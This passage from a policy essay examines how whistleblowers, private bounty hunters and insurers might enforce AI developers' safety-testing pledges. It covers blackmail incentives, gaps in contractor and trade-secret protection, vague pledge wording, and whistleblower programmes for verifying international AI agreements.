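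The post also notes that if the whole fine goes to the informant, offenders can turn themselves in and pay the money to themselves. A developer could do this by having a friendly employee report it first. The bounty therefore has to be smaller than the fine, but Hanson explains in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (Overcoming Bias) that a large gap encourages hunters to blackmail offenders. In the example, a hunter with good evidence could offer to stay silent for $1 billion. The hunter would get ten times the bounty, the insurer would save $4 billion, and the public would never hear about the skipped test.

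Such deals are risky for the insurer because another hunter may find the same evidence, and the blackmailer can demand more money later. Hanson would still ban them, along with most contact between hunters and insurers, if the fine had to be much larger than the bounty. His example of a large gap is a fine more than three times the bounty, and here the fine is 50 times the bounty.

That ban would harm AI safety. A hunter who learns that a developer is about to skip a test could warn the insurer, which could insist that the developer run it. If hunters may not talk to insurers and are paid a bounty only after a breach, they have a strong incentive to wait for the release. Hanson accepts that his system might have to forgo hunters' help in preventing crimes.

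The scheme also requires insurers that can pay $5 billion and are willing to cover deliberate breaches, though courts might not allow such cover. Extinction Bounties, a site that promotes the idea, suggests jail for offenders who can't pay. Jailing someone for a company's breach would mean proving that person's guilt. Bounty hunting therefore seems more useful as a source of ideas for a public programme than as a replacement for one. For instance, letting an insurer inspect test logs would be useful even without private hunters.

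### Reporting from inside an AI company

At an AI company, only a few people may know that a test was skipped, and some of them may be contractors. In the earlier example, ten insiders each had a 3.7% chance of reporting, which raised p from 5% to 20%. If four of the ten are contractors who stay silent because the law doesn't protect them, p rises to only about 15%, and the break-even penalty increases from $5 billion to almost $7 billion. Extending protection to contractors would be a cheap way to bring p back to 20%.

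Reporting can also expose an engineer's spouse to retaliation. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI, and SB 53 does not protect the spouse if their employer punishes them for the engineer's report.

Trade secret law limits what an engineer can hand over and to whom. Evidence of a skipped test may include details of how the model works that rivals would pay to see. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, or one who gives documents to a newspaper. Hanson's scheme would need a new exception, because a private bounty hunter isn't a government official.

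LawAI thinks these limits serve a purpose, because without them a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees and calling the disclosure whistleblowing. A secure government office that received all such reports would protect both the secrets and the informant. Its staff would need to understand model testing well enough to recognise a breach.

The engineer may also be unable to tell whether her company has broken its pledge. If the framework promises to "evaluate models appropriately", one manager may honestly consider a shortened test appropriate while another considers it a sham. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, even after both had studied the text. An employee faced with such unclear wording cannot be sure that a court would find she had reasonable cause to report.

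Vague wording in a pledge also makes the reward less likely. Suppose the engineer has a 25% chance of receiving one if the conduct clearly counts as a breach, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does. Her chance of a reward is then 12.5%, and the reward she needs doubles from $56 million to $112 million. A more precise pledge would bring the figure back to $56 million at almost no cost.

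Beri and Baker suggest an advice service that could tell employees whether they have reasonable cause before they risk anything. This seems especially useful for AI, where the person who notices a missing test may know very little about law.

### Whistleblowers in international agreements

Whistleblowers could also help governments check each other's promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, such as a rule that every frontier model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips, which intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews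 with staff, and spying.

Hardware-based layers may eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers solve several hard problems. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and could start much sooner. It could also uncover cheating that devices in known data centres would miss, including a data centre that a government has kept secret.

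If whistleblowers would expose a violation 20% of the time and monitoring devices would independently catch it 50% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. But a government that can keep its staff silent may also be able to tamper with the devices, so the combined chance would probably be lower in practice.

Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government can choose people who believe in the project and imprison anyone who talks to a foreign inspector. A reward is worth little to an informant who can't leave the country to spend it, so an agreement would also have to offer safe passage and a new home, probably for the informant's family too. Even then, many people who would report an employer for skipping a safety test would refuse to betray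 their government.
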